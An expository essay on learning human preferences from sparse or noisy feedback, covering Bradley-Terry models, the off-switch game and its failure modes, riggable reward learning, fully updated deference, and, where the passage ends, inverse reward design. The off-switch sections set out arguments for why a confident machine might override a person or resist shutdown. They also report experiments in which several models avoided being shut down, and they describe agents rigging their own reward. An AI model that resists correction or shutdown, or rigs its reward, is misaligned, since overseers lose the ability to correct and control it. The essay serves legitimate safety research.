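# Preference learning from sparse, noisy or ambiguous feedback, and the case for cautious exploration

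## Learning what people want from little evidence

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or say. It usually produces a reward function, which economists call a utility function. This function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The "true" reward function expresses what the person actually wants. A system looks for the behaviour that scores highest under its reward function, whether or not that function is the true one.

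The evidence rarely settles which reward function is correct. A system can act on its best guess, or it can assign probabilities to several candidates and take that uncertainty into account when it acts. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) state a common hope for the second approach, that a robot unsure of its reward function can avoid risks or ask for help where the right answer is unclear. The same hope extends to exploration, meaning actions a system takes partly to find out how good they are. In both cases, whether the system is careful also depends on factors other than its uncertainty.

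An assistant that books flights for one traveller is enough to show why. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a research task around such an assistant, and Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cut it down to a size where exact calculation is possible. In the smaller version each flight $x$ has four features $\phi(x)$: departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The traveller has a weight $\theta$ for each feature, taken from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward of a flight is the weighted sum

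$$r_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x).$$

A weight of −1 on price means the traveller strongly prefers cheap flights, and a weight of 0 means price does not matter. There are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible reward functions, excluding the one for a traveller who is indifferent to everything. In each round the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller wanted.

The traveller could in principle write the weights down, but most people can't. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give this as a main reason for learning reward functions at all. They argue that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and that everyday tasks, unlike video games, don't come with a score.

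### What counts as evidence

The traveller's past bookings are demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from such behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. The assistant could also ask the traveller to compare two itineraries or rate one out of ten. If it recommends Flight 1 and the traveller replies that Flight 2 was the right one, the reply is a correction.

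Instructions can also be evidence of what a person wants beyond the immediate request. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" about a flight that is also expensive. The choice alone would fit a preference for expensive JetBlue flights. But the traveller named the airline, not the price, so they probably chose the flight for the airline and may still prefer to pay less. Lin and colleagues' model makes this kind of inference by estimating how likely a person with each candidate reward function would be to phrase the request that way. It was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that use language only to identify an action. Some of the volunteers who supplied the sentences tried to describe their whole reward function, but still left unclear how they would trade one feature against another.

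Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's written reward function as further evidence of what the designer wants. The designer had certain situations in mind and may have forgotten others, so the function is much less informative about the forgotten ones.

### Sparse, noisy and ambiguous feedback

To measure the effect of sparse feedback, meaning few judgements, Qiu and colleagues programmed an assistant that does the probability calculation exactly. After seeing one choice, it picked the right flight from a new list of three 58% of the time, rising to 81% after five choices. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The simulated travellers always take the flight with the highest reward, so, ties aside, the assistant's remaining errors come from having seen too few choices. Volunteers in the assistant's role did much worse with the same evidence, improving from 39% to 47%. Most language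 models from 2024 and 2025 barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions one reason, which is that the models assume everyone wants the cheapest option and don't revise this general guess in response to a particular traveller's choices.

More feedback helps only if the learner can use it. In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, on example conversations. When the examples showed the exact calculator's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds, the model reached 76% after five choices. When the examples always showed the correct flight, it reached 61%. A model seems to learn how far to trust limited evidence from educated guesses, but not from correct answers that no one could yet have worked out.

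Feedback is noisy when the same question gets different answers. The traveller takes the 7 a.m. flight on Monday and turns down an identical one on Thursday, or clicks the wrong button. When many people answer, as in the training of language models, they also disagree with each other. Even rare noise can badly mislead a learner that makes no allowance for it. The exact calculator of Qiu and colleagues discards every reward function that conflicts with any choice so far, so one mistake by the traveller could give the true reward function a probability of zero, and no later evidence would raise it again. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, put random choices into the flight task. The trained models agreed with the ideal recommendation about as often as before when one choice was random, but significantly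 less often when three were. If the errors do not all favour the same answer, repeating the question and averaging the answers will cancel them out.

Ambiguous feedback is harder to deal with. Suppose that on every list the cheapest flight also leaves first. A traveller who wants to save money and a traveller who likes early starts will make the same choices, and a thousand more such lists won't help the assistant tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this ambiguity formally. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a source would produce, in unlimited quantity, if $R$ were the true reward function. The source is ambiguous between $R_1$ and $R_2$ whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$.

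Some ambiguity does no harm. In the flight task, a traveller with weights of −0.5 on price and duration picks the same flight from every possible list as a traveller with weights of −1 on both, so flight recommendations can ignore the difference. Eighty of the 624 reward functions duplicate another in this way, which means choices can distinguish at most 544 types of traveller. Skalse and colleagues apply the same test generally, treating ambiguity as tolerable if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

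The test has to be repeated when the use changes. If the airline starts to sell its cheapest seats on night flights, the thrifty traveller and the early riser will want different tickets, and the assistant's perfect record on the old lists doesn't show which ticket its user wants. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this problem for a broad class of data sources, in a setting where reward can depend on what an action leads to. If actions start to have different consequences from those in training, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly can rank the affected actions in any order. A different kind of evidence does help. Combining two sources with different blind spots leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. But most of the sources in their catalogue have similar blind spots as long as the environment stays the same, so a list on which the cheap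 flight leaves late may be more useful than a new type of question about the old lists.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the posterior

To learn from noisy comparisons, a system needs an assumption about how people err. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

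Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two options with equal rewards. If option A's reward is higher by 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring A, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo published the formula in 1928, Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice.

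The formula depends only on the gap between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Comparisons do reveal the size of the gap, because people err less often when it is larger. Under this model, the traveller with weights of −1 chooses the better flight more consistently than the traveller with weights of −0.5, so the frequency of their mistakes distinguishes two people who would make the same choices if they never erred. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons with this kind of noise are less ambiguous than comparisons with none. They add that this result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly this form.

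With little data, the model can infer an implausibly extreme preference. Suppose a traveller chooses between a cheap flight with a stop, A, and a more expensive direct flight, B, and picks A in all three comparisons. Let $d$ be the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. The probability of these choices is $\sigma(d)^3$, which is 0.125 at $d = 0$, 0.39 at $d = 1$ and 0.86 at $d = 3$, and keeps rising towards 1 as $d$ grows. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$, the value that makes the observed data most probable, is therefore infinite, which would mean that the traveller would never book the direct flight.

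L. R. Ford worked out in 1957 when this happens. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) states his condition for finite estimates, which is that for every split of the options into two groups, something in the second group has beaten something in the first at least once. Here B has never won, so the condition fails. The problem remains when the options have features. With four features, if the feature differences in four comparisons are linearly independent, some set of weights gets all four comparisons right. Doubling those weights always improves the fit, so again there is no finite best value.

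Bayes' rule gives a more sensible answer by combining the data $D$ with a prior, the probabilities that the learner gave to each reward function $R$ beforehand:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to demonstrations, assuming that an expert is more likely to take an action the more reward it leads to. They argued for computing a probability distribution because a typical set of demonstrations has several reasonable explanations.

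For the two flights, suppose that the assistant starts with a standard normal prior on each flight's reward. The gap then has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$3\log\sigma(d) - \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3(1-\sigma(d)) = d/2$, so $d \approx 1.3$. At that gap, the traveller would choose A about 78% of the time. The posterior still leaves about an 8% chance that the traveller likes B better.

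The estimate depends a good deal on the prior. With a variance of 20 instead of 2, the same three choices give a most probable gap of about 3.0 and a 95% preference for A. The prior also makes the estimate less sensitive to any single choice. If the traveller had chosen B once in the three comparisons, the maximum-likelihood gap would have dropped from infinity to 0.7, and the most probable gap under the original prior from 1.3 to 0.4.

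A point estimate is a single reward function that a system uses as if it were certainly right, such as the maximum-likelihood estimate or the most probable reward function under the posterior. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model as the standard way to fit the reward that developers then train language models to maximise. An agent that uses the whole posterior often acts the same way as one that uses a point estimate.

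### When uncertainty changes nothing

An agent that maximises expected reward, acts once and cannot learn more behaves exactly as if the posterior mean were the true reward function, however uncertain it is. For rewards that are linear in features, the proof takes two lines. Let $\bar\theta = \mathbb{E}[\theta]$ be the posterior mean of the weights. Then for every option $a$

$$\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a)] = \mathbb{E}[\theta \cdot \phi(a)] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\phi(a) = r_{\bar\theta}(a),$$

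$$\text{and so}\quad \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a)] = \arg\max_a r_{\bar\theta}(a).$$

The spread of the posterior no longer appears in the expression. If an option's outcome is random, $\phi(a)$ stands for its average features and the same proof holds.

Linearity is not very restrictive. Ramachandran and Amir prove the result for plans of many steps and for any reward function on a finite set of states, since each state can have its own feature. The total reward of a fixed plan is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it passes through, so the plan with the highest expected reward across the possible reward functions is also the best plan for their average. If the reward functions are neural networks, the average must be taken over their scores, not their internal weights.

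The posterior mean need not be the most probable reward function, and the difference can change the decision. Suppose the assistant has narrowed the traveller down to two types. With probability 0.6 the traveller cares mildly about price (weight −0.5) and not about duration. With probability 0.4 the traveller cares strongly about duration (weight −1) and not about price. The mean weights are −0.3 on price and −0.4 on duration. Three flights are on offer:

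| Flight (price, duration) | Reward if price matters (0.6) | Reward if duration matters (0.4) | Reward under the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and slow (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Dear and fast (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| In between (0.3, 0.3) | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.21 |

An assistant that acts on the most probable reward function books the slow flight. An assistant that maximises expected reward books the one in between, which is the best choice for neither type of traveller. This choice depends only on the mean weights, so it is not a response to uncertainty, even though it looks cautious. The assistant would book the same flight if it knew for certain that the weights were −0.3 and −0.4, or if it were far more uncertain about them but the mean were unchanged.

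Some researchers distrust the mean for this reason. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the mean can imply behaviour that conflicts with the person's own demonstrations, because it averages in many reward functions that fit them poorly. The objection applies only if the learner allows for errors in the person's choices. If every candidate reward function ranks the traveller's past choices first, their average does too. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the highest peak of a posterior with several peaks represents it poorly. The proof above shows they are right for an agent that aims for the most reward on average, but it doesn't address the separate aim of finding the single most likely explanation of the traveller's past behaviour.

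The result shows up in working systems. The exact calculator of Qiu and colleagues keeps a full posterior rather than committing to one reward function, but it recommends whichever flight is best under the posterior mean. The rest of the posterior matters only between rounds, when it determines how far the traveller's next choice moves the mean. The traveller reveals the right flight whatever the assistant recommends, so the assistant would learn nothing extra by recommending a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning instead, because maximising expected reward would, they write, "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

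Each of the cases that follow therefore has to supply something further before uncertainty about the reward changes what an agent does.

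## The off-switch game: when asking beats acting

The result above assumes that the agent cannot learn more before it acts, and the off-switch game changes that condition. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot can propose an action and wait for a person to approve or reject it. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the wider problem as designing agents that shut down on request, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

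### The game and its theorem

Both players want whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the robot's action would be. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, with doing nothing worth 0. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which yields $U$
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, which yields $U$ if the person approves and 0 if the person switches the robot off.

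Suppose the person approves exactly when $U \ge 0$. Asking is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and its advantage over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, $\Delta$ cannot be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, $\Delta$ is greater than zero and asking is the only optimal choice.

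The size of the advantage has a simple form. Let $G$ be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and $L$ the expected harm from the cases where it is bad:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0).$$

Acting is worth $G - L$ and asking is worth $G$. Asking is therefore better than acting by $L$, because the person blocks the harmful actions, and better than doing nothing by $G$, because the person allows the helpful ones, so $\Delta = \min(G, L)$. The theorem holds even for a robot that is almost sure the person will approve, although $L$, and therefore the advantage, is then small.

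Waiting helps only if the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield $U$ some of the time and 0 the rest, which is never better on average than choosing the better of acting and doing nothing. A person who reaches for the switch, by contrast, gives the robot evidence that the action is bad. Thorstad illustrates the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences with a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. Similarly, the robot may prefer acting to doing nothing until somebody objects, and then prefer doing nothing.

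*The Off-Switch Game* compares this reasoning to a theorem about the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to be if the agent learns something first. I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. If $e$ ranges over the possible results of an observation and $a$ over the available actions, then

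$$\sum_{e} p(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a].$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. After the observation, the agent could still take the action that looked best beforehand, and on average this would be worth the same as choosing it now. Picking the best action for each result is at least as good on average. In the off-switch game, the observation is the person's yes or no.

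Good's theorem requires the observation to be free and to leave the agent's options and utility function unchanged. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. Most objections to the off-switch game come from cases where one of these conditions fails.

### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

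Now suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40. Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking. If the time Alice spent answering reduced that value by 1, Rob should just book.

Asking also loses value if Rob can get the answer wrong. The line may be bad, or Alice may say yes out of politeness. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that Rob receives the opposite of her true preference, whatever that preference is. Rob then misses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the good bookings and makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the bad ones, so asking is worth

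$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G - \varepsilon L = G - \varepsilon(G+L).$$

This exceeds $G - L$, the value of booking outright, as long as $\varepsilon < L/(G+L)$, so asking is better below that threshold. For the less confident Rob, $G = 18$ and $L = 0.4 \times 20 = 8$. For the more confident Rob, $G = 40.5$ and $L = 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book without asking | Ask, with no errors | Ask, with error rate $\varepsilon$ | Asking stops paying at |
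|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | $18 - 26\varepsilon$ | 8/26, about 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$ | 0.5/41, about 1.2% |

An assistant that is unsure about Alice should therefore ask her even over a terrible phone line, while one that is 90% sure she will like the hotel should stop asking once it mishears about one answer in eighty. The threshold approaches zero as $L$ does, so for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will do better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask.

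### Listening without obeying

Neth points out that Good's theorem still holds in the version with errors. The two seem to conflict only if deferring is confused with learning. The theorem covers only an agent that keeps all its options, whereas an assistant that defers has to do what it hears, so it can't hear "no" and book anyway.

If the confident Rob mishears 2% of the time, then after a "no" it thinks there is about an 84% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel. Booking it is still worth about 2.8 on average, because Alice would lose little if she dislikes it and gain a lot if she likes it. Rob would book after either answer, so asking has no value. Asking stops being useful at exactly the error rate where a "no" would no longer change what Rob does. Rob could be willing to listen to Alice and still ignore her, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

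Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule her if the message was probably garbled and Rob started with reasonable beliefs. But once answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on his prior. The off-switch game was meant to avoid having to write down the correct reward function, and a designer who can't do that probably can't write down the correct prior either.

In the hotel example, at an error rate of 2%, the confident Rob expects to gain only 0.32 by booking without asking. If the less confident belief is the accurate one, booking without asking loses about 7.5. A fixed rule that Rob must ask would therefore sacrifice little by Rob's own estimate, and could prevent a much larger loss if Rob's prior is wrong. The reason for such a rule is the designer's doubt about the prior, which Rob's own calculation doesn't include.

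Neth also applies the argument to irreversible decisions, using another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If a machine is confident that people would accept the plan but slightly doubts that it would understand their answer, it may go ahead without asking. A machine that almost always defers is not very reassuring if the exceptions include decisions like this one.

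### What kind of errors people make

A 1.2% threshold looks very strict, but it depends on an assumption about Alice's errors. Neth makes them equally likely whether she loves the hotel or barely prefers it. *The Off-Switch Game* instead has the person approve with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more random decisions. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to a choice between the action and doing nothing, so most mistakes happen when little is at stake. With errors of this kind, the confident Rob should keep asking until Alice gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time overall. At that point she would turn down a hotel worth 5 about a third of the time, but a hotel worth 45 only about once in a thousand.

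When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of asking is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the chance of approval responds to $U$. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler's use of a switch would say almost nothing about whether the car was driving well. Both facts count against giving the toddler the switch.

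Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and that the person's errors are logistic. They found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever it believes and however the person makes mistakes.

In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most useful to its customers when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but lowered its value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have reason not to make a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies just so that it asks more often, though overconfidence is also a problem because it makes a robot hard to correct.

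### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Alice knows everything relevant about the hotel. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, look at what happens when each side has some information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

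| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where the code does more harm than good on average, and yes on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running the older code without asking and asking only about the newer code. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, but the newer code can crash the computer. The expected payoff of this policy is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person makes no mistakes in this example and both sides want the same thing.

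The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say which code it has. The person can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial remedies are less reliable, because in some games giving the person more information, or letting the two sides exchange a limited message, makes the optimal assistant defer less often. This matters more for very capable machines, the ones people worry about most, because they are likely to have observed much that they cannot explain in a short message.

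### Cautious agents that refuse to ask

Neth separately objects that some agents do not value free information. Good's theorem is about agents that maximise expected utility. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. Such agents sometimes do better by their own standard if they avoid evidence, because they are especially sensitive to the risk that it will mislead them.

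An assistant could rank its options by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of the possibilities. This example uses the worst half. The hotel is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice, and the assistant mishears her 20% of the time.

Without asking, the assistant won't book, because the worst half of the possibilities are all worth −40. If it asked and heard "yes", there would be an 80% chance that Alice likes the hotel. The worst half would then average 20, so it would book. If it heard "no", it would do nothing. Before it asks, this plan has a 10% chance of −40, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 60. The worst half of these outcomes includes only the −40s and some of the 0s, so it averages −8. Doing nothing scores 0, so the assistant prefers not to ask, even though the question is free and asking would keep all its options open. An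 agent that maximises expected reward would ask, since asking is worth 20 and booking outright only 10.

Two kinds of caution therefore conflict. Caution about bad outcomes leads this assistant to leave the hotel unbooked, which is safe enough, but also stops it from checking with Alice, which is the kind of caution the off-switch game was meant to produce. A designer who wants both would have to add a separate requirement to ask, or use a measure of risk whose assessments don't change as answers come in.

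Agents without precise probabilities can avoid information for similar reasons. Even an expected-utility maximiser may do so if it isn't certain it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so Neth argues that a realistic agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Any such probability, however small, creates some situation in which refusing free information is the better choice. Neth's objection shows that agents aren't guaranteed to defer, but he doesn't estimate how often they would refuse.

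It is also unclear how well this theory describes language models, which developers don't build to follow an explicit decision rule. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them, the resistance disappeared. This doesn't fit a drive for self-preservation very well. A simpler explanation is that the models resisted because they had an unfinished task and no clear sign that the shutdown should take priority over it.

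### When the answer changes the goal

Good's theorem also assumes that new information does not change the utility function. The off-switch game meets this condition because $U$ is fixed before the robot moves. In other designs, the reward function depends on what the agent has asked and heard, so the agent may avoid a question because the answer could give it a goal that rates poorly under its current reward function.

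*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The paper models the story as a small grid. One square holds money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and another holds a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent asks determines which reward function is correct. Until then, the agent's reward function is an even mixture of the two.

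In one version, the agent already knows that both parents will say "doctor". If it asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it doesn't ask, its reward function stays mixed, and it can walk straight to the money for a nominal score of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, which is what it learns to do. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, this scores −0.1, while walking straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

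This agent is certain what the answer would be, but its designers' rule changes the reward function only when it hears the answer. A Bayesian learner with the same knowledge would already give the doctor's reward function a probability of 1, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

The same flaw can make an agent ask pointless questions. In another version, the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walks to the mother and back to make the banker's reward function official, and scores 9.5. An agent that treated the mother's known answer as correct would go straight to the money and score 9.9.

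Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. Formally, if $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every $\pi$. The agent that avoids the question breaks this rule. Its expected reward function is an even mixture if it stays silent and the doctor's reward function if it asks. Under an unriggable process, the reward functions that the possible answers lead to would average out to the current one. The proof of Good's theorem would then go through as before, so the agent would have no reason to avoid a free question.

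An unriggable learning process still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. One reward function rewards a win for white and the other a win for black, and normally the agent gets the one that matches its colour. Before the toss, it can choose to swap them, so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance of getting the reward function that favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap.

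To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent only learns about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The difference between the two shows up when each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the mother's answer is the correct one. An agent that accepts whichever answer it hears first will ask the father, because he is closer. It expects to score 5.2 but truly scores 2.45 on average. An agent that treats only the mother's answer as evidence makes the longer trip and truly scores 5.0.

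Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

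The fix reduces human control. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to get a great deal right in advance. They would also need to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. A similar problem led people to have machines learn reward functions in the first place.

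### Fully updated deference

Even with an uninfluenceable process and a person who never errs, each answer leaves the robot with less to learn. As its uncertainty shrinks, so does $\Delta$, and a robot certain about $U$ gains nothing by asking. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges a related limitation, that the person's decision is the only source of information in the game. With other sources, a robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

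Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a powerful machine that thinks people want the world filled with either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and gives each of the other two goals a probability of one half.

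Suppose the machine is choosing between two equally likely goals, and scores 100 for pursuing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Guessing scores an average of 50, and so does splitting its effort evenly between the two. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, and score perhaps 60. Shutting down is then the best of these options, even though people are much worse at the job. With more candidate goals, the machine's guess is less likely to be right, so the case for shutting down is stronger.

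But the machine can also avoid being shut down, find out which goal is correct by asking people or watching them, and then pursue that goal for a score close to 100. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist the switch while it is still uncertain. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult people, but it can do that without leaving them in control.

Arbital considers whether designers could block this by making the machine believe it can't learn the goal from observation. But the machine defers only because it believes people's behaviour tracks the correct goal, and if their behaviour does track it, watching them is informative. If no observation could show which goal is correct, the machine would maximise the average of the remaining candidate goals, as in the result for an agent that cannot learn more.

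Russell disputed the objection in an exchange, published by Astral Codex Ten, with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that staying switched on to observe is itself an action, and that people might object to it, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain how they would respond, it should propose this action too and let them decide. He also argued that the paperclip story depends on an absurd prior that gives zero probability to everything people really want, and that if the prior left out the exact truth but included something 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

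Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, not when it becomes certain, and that it can anticipate that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that under any learning rule people currently know how to write, the average of the remaining reward functions would be far from human values. They mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a model of human preferences that no available evidence would correct. This can happen through misspecification, where the learner's assumptions leave out the truth.

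The objection has a stronger reply if the prior does include the truth. The machine resists shutdown because it expects to serve people's real goals better by staying on. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards, so its resistance benefits them. Otherwise it has a false belief, and a more capable machine should have fewer of those. On this account, fully updated deference combines two other problems, a bad prior and the difficulty of building machines that keep their beliefs accurate when developers may select them for getting results.

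The reply correctly identifies the source of the failure, but accepting it means giving up much of what people hoped to get from uncertainty. People want a machine that accepts correction because its designers may have chosen a bad prior or a bad way of learning. If the designers knew how to build a learner that reaches the right answer given unlimited data, they would have much less need for an off switch. Uncertainty about the reward can't replace such a learner, because in the long run the machine acts on whatever its learning procedure converges to.

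Uncertainty could still be useful while that limit is far away. If research on how people make decisions keeps pace with AI, a machine's best guess about human values might remain good enough to act on at each stage. But even then, uncertainty would mainly prevent misunderstandings about what people want. It would do less to prevent the worst disasters, since a capable machine would have little doubt that people don't want to be killed.

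## Lavaland: planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence

In the off-switch game, the robot can ask a person before it acts. A robot working far from its designer often can't, and has only the reward function she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this situation called inverse reward design. The robot infers what the designer could have meant, then picks a plan that does tolerably well even under the least favourable interpretation. If it maximised expected reward instead, as is usual, its uncertainty would make no difference.

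In the Lavaland example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think about lava. When Rob comes across some, her function assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into it.

### What a written reward function reveals

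Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function Alice wrote a "proxy" and the situations she had in mind the "training environment". They assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy when the behaviour it would produce in that environment better serves what she truly wants.

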